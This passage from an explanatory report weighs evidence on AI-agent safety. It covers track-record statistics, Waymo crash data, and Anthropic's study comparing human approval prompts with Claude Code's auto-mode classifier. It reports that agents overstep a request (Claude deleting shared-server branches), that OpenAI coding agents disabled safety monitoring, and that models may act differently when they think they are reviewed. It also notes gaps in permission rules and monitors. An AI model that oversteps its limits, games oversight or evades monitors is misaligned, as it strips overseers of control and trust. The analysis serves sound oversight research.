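OpenAI claims to have found part of the link that such a comparison would establish. It reports that when a model improved on the tests built from real incidents, its behaviour in live use also became safer. But OpenAI gives no failure rates for either setting, so outsiders can't tell how closely the tests predicted the improvement. The hundredfold difference from the ChatGPT software is between two set-ups within a test, and the DreamGym results described earlier compare one sandbox with another, so neither measures how well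 sandbox results carry over to live use. According to The Tribune, Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web use stopped all the cases it had reported, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

OpenAI could publish how often one model version broke a user's restriction per 1,000 long tasks, both in the incident-derived tests and in monitored internal use. It presumably has most of the records it would need. To make the two figures comparable, it would have to use the same monitor and the same definition of a violation for both, and have people check a random sample for violations that the monitor missed.

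## How much a good track record proves

The shop can use its agent's log, but not a sandbox, to learn how often the agent fails with real customers. Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 real requests a day for 30 days and has never exposed a payment record. The log supports a much weaker claim than the manager's hoped-for conclusion that leaks are extremely rare.

### What a clean month shows

If the agent leaks a record with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance small, say 5%:

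(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* is about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 clean cases the bound is 1 in 10,000, and an agent with that failure rate would leak a record about every ten days. An agent at the upper bound would fail about once in every third of the clean period, however long that period is.

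The 95% confidence in this bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, the shop would also have to state what it believed about the agent before the run.

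To show that the leak rate is below 1 in a million, the shop needs three million cases without a leak, which would take more than eight years. A single leak would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million cases, or 13 years. The shop would also have to keep the same version of the agent throughout, because a record is evidence only about the version that produced it. Common mistakes are far easier to rule out, since 60 cases without an error are enough to show that an error rate is below 5%.

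### How a weak agent gets promoted

Promotion rules usually allow a few corrections. Suppose a rule promotes an agent that needs at most two corrections in 100 outputs, and the agent's true correction rate is 5%. The agent has a 0.6% chance of needing none, a 3.1% chance of needing one, and an 8.1% chance of needing two, so it passes about 12% of the time.

An agent with a true error rate of 5% would also pass the shop's own rule for late parcels, at most 3% corrections in a window of 200, about 12% of the time. The agent it promoted had 5 corrections in 200, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.2% on its error rate. Promoting it was still a reasonable bet, because the shop breaks even at an error rate of roughly 5%. The same evidence would be far too weak for an action with costlier mistakes.

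If the rule requires the 5% agent to pass three separate windows of 100, its chance of passing falls to about 0.2%. But good agents also fail more often. An agent with a true correction rate of 2% passes one window 68% of the time and all three only 31% of the time.

The odds change again if the manager keeps checking until the agent passes. With one window a day, the 5% agent has a 72% chance of passing at least one of the first ten. If the rule requires three passes in a row, the agent still has about a 40% chance of meeting it at some point in a year. This can happen without cheating if a manager who is eager to reduce reviews checks again each day.

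Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The shop chooses a correction rate it would be happy with, such as 2%, and one it wants to exclude, such as 5%. The agent starts with a score of 1. Each output multiplies the score by the output's probability at a 2% rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate:

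- An output that needs no correction multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03.
- A corrected output multiplies the score by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.

The shop promotes the agent when its score reaches 20. For an agent with a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1, so its score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The weak agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being promoted, however often the manager checks the score.

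Under this test, 97 clean outputs in a row are enough, and each correction adds about 30 to the number required. An agent with a 2% correction rate needs about 250 outputs on average, or two and a half days of late parcels. The test clearly improves on fixed windows and has almost no drawbacks, though the guarantee fails if the manager restarts the score whenever it looks bad.

### What other evidence can add

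Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude if a program has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

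*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

The chance of another clean run of the same length is therefore one half. After a clean month, the refund agent would have a 50% chance of a second clean month and about an 8% chance of a clean year.

Prior knowledge enters through two constants, *a* and *b*:

((*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

If *a* is 1, *b* works like extra clean time the observer has already seen. To be 90% sure of a clean year after a clean month, the shop would need prior knowledge equivalent to about nine years of clean work. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer can be confident of very high reliability after a feasible test only by starting with very strong beliefs, which need good justification.

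They examine several possible reasons for confidence and find that most give only modest support. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twelve releases without a severe failure would give the thirteenth a 93% chance of avoiding one, and only if it closely resembles the others. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the program, which may not match the program in the environment where it runs. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

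Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in putting the safety functions into separate, simple parts, and in arranging the surroundings so that nobody depends on extremely reliable software. For the refund agent, this means a hard limit that people can inspect. Suppose inspectors are 90% sure that the agent has no way to reach any card number, and so can't leak one. Whatever the leak rate would be if they are wrong, the chance of a clean year is at least 90% before the agent handles its first request, and at least 92% after a clean month. Without the inspection, the figure after a clean month was 8%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the inspection.

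This kind of calculation, which takes the most pessimistic answer compatible with what the assessor can defend, is called conservative Bayesian inference. Its users stress how much the remaining doubt matters. In an example from Strigini (2025), the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission if the safety argument is right, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the doubt about the argument. A track record is useful here because a system that fails once in 100 missions would probably fail early. By the rule of three, 300 missions without a mishap would be strong evidence against a failure rate that high.

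In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades and found their basic message still valid. They also said they had never set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the results can be trusted only if the test set-up and the program that judges the outcomes can be trusted. The shop's sandbox has the same weakness.

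### What self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any AI systems that do risky work without a person in control. An early estimate suggested that this record would never be long enough to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that the cars would need to travel 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour (recounted in Strigini, 2021). The figure comes from applying the rule of three to a human rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, and it assumes that the cars kill nobody over that distance.

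An assessor who starts with strong evidence of safety needs to see less driving. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a figure of 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. The driving only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, which roughly doubles the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. But the assessor would need good reasons for starting with such confidence.

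Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the company's summary combines them with serious injuries. On more frequent kinds of crash, the record is long enough to be convincing:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same areas | Difference |
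|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Human drivers have serious crashes often enough that even 14 million miles without one would have been good evidence that the cars do better.

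These are the company's own comparisons, though they rest on crash reports that federal rules require. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examines an earlier part of the record, about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because no other company had published its driverless mileage.

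Waymo removed its safety drivers before it had this evidence. According to IIHS, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles a year after that, and a limited service started in Austin in 2024. In early 2023 it reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). A million miles without a death can show only that the death rate is below about 300 times the human average, so the decision to remove the drivers had to rest on other evidence. Waymo says it judges each release beforehand by a safety case, a structured argument with test results, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

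So far the record suggests that it does, at least in the conditions the cars have driven in. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. A company with a less careful process could have followed the same timetable and caused many crashes before the problem showed up in its statistics.

While the cars still had safety drivers, companies and journalists closely watched how often the drivers took over. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trend in these take-overs is useful for planning but can't by itself support a claim about safety. The falling correction rate at the refund desk is similar. A drop from 9% to 2.5% helps the manager decide how many reviewers to schedule next month, but the manager can learn almost nothing about leaks from it.

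### When the sums are too generous

All these calculations assume that past cases are independent samples of the agent's future work. That assumption is rarely quite true, and most departures from it make a record look better than it is.

Easy cases usually come first. The shop's 30,000 clean cases include only about 1,200 disputed deliveries above $50, so for that task the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 400 on the failure rate. Adding more easy cases would not lower it much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example with a self-driving car that has completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car meets its target, and confidence then levels off. The new setting in this example was milder than the old one, so the old evidence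 would justify less confidence after a move from easy refunds to difficult ones.

Cases can also resemble one another too closely. If a storm delays 100 parcels, the agent faces one situation 100 times. If the 30,000 cases came in groups of ten near-identical ones, they would count as about 3,000 independent cases, and the bound would rise to 1 in 1,000.

A vendor can collect cases much faster by pooling records from many customers. A thousand shops with the same agent would produce three million cases in three days. These cases are evidence about the average failure rate, but all the copies use the same model and so share its faults. When a courier changes the meaning of "delivered", every copy goes wrong on the same day. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January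 1990.

Adding a second model as a checker gives less protection than you would expect from multiplying the two error rates, because both models may find the same cases hard. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25%. But if neither model is ever wrong on the easiest 90% of cases, and each is independently wrong on half of the remaining 10%, both are wrong on 2.5% of all cases, ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs even if the teams never communicate.

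An agent with a good record on single steps may still fail often on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. In *From Determinism to Delegation*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a 95% success rate per step, which leaves a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could fail at no more than about one step in 2,000, and confirming this would take 6,000 steps without a failure.

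Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because one error can lead to others, but the actual success rate can be higher. If the errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks will succeed than the formula predicts, and an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes repair it. The shop can avoid the question by recording one success or failure for each whole task, such as correcting 400 double charges.

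A log also records only the failures that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate doubles, so 30,000 apparently clean cases support a bound no lower than 1 in 5,000. Leaks are especially easy to miss, since a stolen card number may not lead to a complaint for months.

Even failures that people notice can mislead if the log records too little about them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. The paper shows that failure counts that don't record the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The refund log should therefore separate undeserved refunds from wrongful refusals.

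### A record gathered under review

The hardest objection is that the shop wants to know how the agent behaves without review, but gathers the record while people are reviewing its work. Salako and Muhammad describe part of this problem in cars. If a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and may get it wrong. As in shadow mode, such a reconstruction is fairly easy for a single refund but not for a long conversation.

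Review may also change what a language-model agent decides. If the agent's instructions say that a colleague will approve each refund, it may propose a doubtful one and let the colleague judge. Once the colleague is gone, it may keep proposing doubtful refunds, which now go straight to customers. Or it may have learned in training to be more careful when it seems to be supervised than when it doesn't. The Claude model that wrote notes to "the reviewer" had picked up a similar habit.

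Collecting more reviewed cases doesn't answer this objection. A million clean cases under review show that the failure rate under review is at most about 3 in a million. If the agent behaves differently without review, that bound doesn't apply to the unreviewed cases, which are the ones the shop cares about.

Random audits answer much of the objection. If the software picks the cases to audit after the agent has acted, the agent can't know which cases will be checked, so the audited cases are a fair sample of its unapproved work. The shop has to keep auditing at a similar rate, because a record from a time when people checked 20% of cases may not describe an agent that expects them to check 1%. Audits are also slow. At 20 a day, a month without errors gives 600 cases and an upper bound of 1 in 200 on the error rate. That is enough for wrong refunds but far too weak for leaks, which an audit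 would discover too late anyway.

The shop can measure the effect of review before it ends approvals altogether. It could stop requiring approval for a random half of the refunds below some low amount, tell the agent truthfully which refunds those are, and have auditors later check the agent's original proposals in both halves. If they find 40 errors in 2,000 refunds that required approval and 80 in 2,000 that didn't, the agent is clearly less careful without review. If the numbers are similar, the earlier record deserves more trust, at least for small refunds.

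For rare dangers, the shop can plant test cases among the live requests to check the agent, much as Weber and Taneja use planted errors to check reviewers. For example, in a conversation that appears unmonitored, an invented customer with a fake card number might try to persuade the agent to send the number to a new address. If the agent resists all 3,000 such attempts, the bound is 1 failure in 1,000 attempts. If real customers make such an attempt in one of every 1,000 conversations, the bound for this kind of leak is 1 in a million conversations. At ten planted cases a day, reaching that bound takes 300 days instead of eight years. The result depends on the agent not recognising the planted cases, and it covers only the kinds of attempt that the shop invented.

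None of these methods can rule out a failure that appears only when the agent has more freedom than it has ever had. The usual response is to expand that freedom slowly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this approach could justify certifying a new aircraft type. Flight tests can't show that the type will be safe over its whole lifetime, perhaps a hundred million flights or more. But they may give enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports the next stage, with a larger fleet.

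Bishop and colleagues turn this idea into a method for planning each stage. They calculate how much longer a system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. If the only evidence is a clean record and the limit is 10%, then under the formula from 1993 the refund agent can handle one-ninth as many further cases as it has handled so far. After 30,000 clean cases, that is about 3,300 more, or just over three days of work. If the vendor installs the agent in ten shops of the same size, the shops will reach that number in eight hours. Each stage should therefore last for a set number of cases rather than a set number of days.

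Limiting the possible harm at each stage can help more than collecting a longer record. If a leak could expose the whole customer database at a cost of $1 million, the permitted leak rate is the 4 in a million calculated earlier. Confirming that rate takes 750,000 clean cases, or more than a century at 20 audits a day. If the shop changes the software so that the agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, and a leak then costs $1,000, the permitted rate rises to 4 in 1,000. Confirming that rate takes 750 clean cases, or about 38 days.

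## How much protection human approval gives

An employee who approves each refund protects the shop only from the mistakes they notice. In the earlier example, a review that caught every error saved an average of $12 on a disputed delivery and cost $4. If the employee catches only a share *h* of the errors, the review saves $12 × *h*, which covers its cost only when *h* is at least a third. Catching 60% of the errors saves $7.20 per case, while catching 14% saves $1.68, less than half of what the review costs.

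So the shop has to know how much an approval catches before it can say what it would lose by dropping that approval. Anthropic measured this in 2026 for the approval prompts in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked on a project set up for the purpose, and approved or refused the agent's commands as they went. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran either way.)

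The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared this with auto mode, a setting in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

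Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester who reviewed everything that auto mode let through would have stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed, raising the total stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89% to 89.6%. If people and auto mode had missed commands independently, the tester would have stopped about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so adding a person gave less extra protection than the separate rates suggest.

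Suppose the same rates apply to the refund agent from the earlier example, which tries to expose a payment record about every ten days. The shop would have a leak about every 12 days if an employee stopped 13.6% of these attempts, and about every three months if a check stopped 89% of them. Even a leak every three months is far too often for such a severe failure.

### What users do in their own projects

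Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were fine. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them probably want a different design and haven't spotted any danger, but they must at least have read the plan.

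Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue: people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users go further and remove prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. These users had given up much of the protection that approval was supposed to provide, as experienced Claude Code users tended to do in the earlier figures.

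Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It rated how severe the harm was, with 7 out of 10 for something like deleting rows from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

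### How far the results reach

Anthropic studied its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result, because an agent that stops less often gets more done. The testers worked on an artificial project, which may have made them careless because none of their own work was at risk, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Neither effect seems large enough to reverse the result, since people would have to notice such commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

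The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different groups of people. People who approve prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more people who never read the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or may have given the agent safer work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, and the safety software may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode, even though it makes up a smaller share of that mode's flagged sessions. Anthropic could show whether this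 happened by publishing the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions for each mode.

The most important limit is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An agent more often does harm by going a little further than its user intended. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to clean up a project's old branches, and Claude also deleted branches on the shared server. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped like this. The check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

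In an independent test with even vaguer instructions, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers ran the test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the check, and deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The test also doesn't show whether people would do better on the same tasks, but it does show that the 89% applies only to obvious dangers.

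The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe. He points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without the check, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. Willison would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm, much as the shop can keep card numbers away from its refund agent.

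### What replaces the approval prompt

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic launched, Claude could read and search files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can undo such edits with version control. Commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project went to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. The classifier plays roughly the same role as the Blocker did in the Atari games, but it follows written rules instead of imitating a person's decisions.

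The check has two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, and blocks it if the case is unclear. If the first stage blocks an action, the second reasons about it and makes the final decision. In tests at launch, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but also raised the share of overstepping actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

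The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a justification that could persuade an employee at the refund desk has no effect on it. But the classifier also lacks context. If Claude cancels "job 123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that number in a list or made it up.

Anthropic's documentation distinguishes two kinds of block. A soft denial covers destructive actions that the user can permit with a specific request. For example, "force-push this branch" would permit overwriting the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" would not. A hard denial applies whatever the user says, and by default it covers sending code or secrets outside. To do this anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

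A hard denial depends on a language model correctly recognising the action, so it is not a hard limit in the sense used here. An organisation that wants a hard limit can write a separate rule that the software applies before the classifier runs. Such rules also have gaps. For example, a rule that requires a person's approval for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push".

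When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. By then, something has clearly gone wrong. But Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so the user may have been away for hours and know little about what the agent was doing.

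Within eight months in 2026, Anthropic largely replaced the approval of single actions in Claude Code with an automated check, through a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company launched the mode as a preview for business teams on 24 March and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. By mid-November auto mode was the starting mode on every Claude Code plan, apart from a few exceptions such as sessions under a health-privacy configuration, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

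Automated monitors can fail too, and in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had disabled safety monitoring or its alerts, as Ghaffary reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026). (An OpenAI researcher said the monitoring was in code the agents were editing and was not watching the agents themselves, according to Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026).)

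### Complacency and lost practice

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, in which people supervising a usually reliable machine check it less carefully than they should. Complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

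Anthropic's testers were in this position because they had a project to finish while the prompts kept arriving. A refund employee who has to clear 200 approvals before going home is in much the same position, and telling them to be more careful will probably not help for long.

Reviewers can also lose their skills, though this happens more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and aware of what the system is doing. It leaves them with the rare and difficult cases, which they are then badly prepared to handle. An employee who has approved the agent's decisions for a year may no longer know how to investigate a disputed delivery, and a new employee may never have learned. Anthropic's experiment couldn't detect this because people don't lose skills in a single session.

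Complacency gives the shop a reason to stop asking employees for routine approvals, but doing so may make them lose practice faster. To keep them in practice, the shop could have each employee decide a few disputed deliveries every week without seeing the agent's proposal, as in shadow mode.

### The case for better human involvement

The testers' poor results can also support the opposite conclusion, that developers should improve human approval before replacing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current approval prompts are designed around the agent's needs rather than the reviewer's. A user has to pursue a goal, judge each step as an expert, remember the agent's plan and foresee the consequences, all while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. A prompt that shows one command on its own does little to help with any of this. On this view, the 13.6% is due to a bad prompt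 at least as much as to the people using it, and users' rejection of 39% of plans shows that they can engage when a decision is worth thinking about.

Their second argument concerns the long-term effect of involving people less. People matter most in rare events that the automation handles badly. If developers respond to poor human approval decisions by reducing human involvement, fewer people will be able to step in when the automated check fails, and human failures will then seem to justify reducing it further.

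Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they did to using search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, which requires the person to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They partly agree that better explanations will solve the problem, but warn that explanations can make people trust a system too much, and that no screen design will help someone who has been approving actions for too many hours.

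Their evidence is strongest on complacency and weaker on lasting loss of skill. For loss of skill, they rely partly on users' own reports and on research into other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether someone who supervises an agent for a year becomes worse at supervising. To find out, researchers would have to follow reviewers for months and regularly test them on the same kinds of planted error.

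An earlier paper led by Mitchell, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), argues that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risk to them. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and recommends semi-autonomous agents that people still partly control. An agent that runs with all checks bypassed comes close to this definition of full autonomy. Claude Code in auto mode does not meet it, because it works within rules that people can set and goes back to people after its actions are repeatedly blocked.

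The argument is persuasive about agents without constraints but helps less in choosing between two partial forms of control. A person who approves every command has full control in principle, but if that person notices one dangerous command in seven, an automated check may give more control in practice. This depends on the kind of danger, since the check did far worse when permissions were vague.

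Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues also agree that software can check some actions while people review others. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement and let software check the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does this, and a manager at Garner Health who won't let the agent send messages to other people without approval. Anthropic differs from Mitchell and colleagues mainly on the default for consequential actions. Its auto mode lets the classifier decide unless the user has written a rule requiring a person's approval, while Mitchell and colleagues want the agent to stop for explicit approval.

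### Making better use of a reviewer's attention

Sending people only the actions that a check flags as dangerous gives them more time for each decision and raises the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous. An employee with an hour to review them all has 3.6 seconds for each. If a check flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, the employee will have about five actions to review each day, with 12 minutes for each, and nearly one in five will be dangerous. The check would still miss about one dangerous action every nine days, so the company should also audit a random sample of the unflagged actions.

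Reviewing several actions at once can also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. An employee who sees 100 proposed refunds in one list may notice that 12 of them go to the same address, which would be almost impossible to notice when reviewing refunds one at a time. But the employee may also approve a long list with one careless click, and this method works only if the refunds can wait for the review.

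Requiring employees to give a reason is meant to make them think before approving a refund. They might have to name the record that shows a parcel was late, or say what evidence would change their decision. At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for 200 refunds a day would take over an hour, and employees would soon paste in the same sentence. Requiring reasons therefore works better after the shop has cut the number of approvals to a few.

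Planted errors show whether a prompt works, though they don't improve it. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of 1,053 people one planted error, which is enough to judge the group but not an individual. If 20 of an employee's 4,000 monthly approvals contain planted errors, an employee who notices 60% of them will catch about 12, and one who notices 14% will catch about 3. The shop could give employees with low scores a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge staff. Employees may also learn to look for the planted errors and miss the real ones.

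Reviewing plans seems the most promising of these remedies, because users already take plans seriously. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends approving a plan only if it names every file or system that will change, any effects outside the project, and a way to undo the work. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In the earlier example, a plan to correct 400 double charges could look sensible, and the agent might still alter 4,000 orders. The shop can prevent this by using software to enforce the plan's limit and stop the agent at the 401st order.

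Researchers could compare the remedies directly by adapting Anthropic's experiment to give the same planted commands to groups of testers who approve single commands, finished batches, or only the actions that a check has flagged, with or without having to give a reason. About 100 testers per group would usually be enough to detect an improvement from 14% to 30%. The planted commands should include both ambiguous and obvious ones, because a careful person might notice that the agent has misunderstood the request even when the automated check doesn't.
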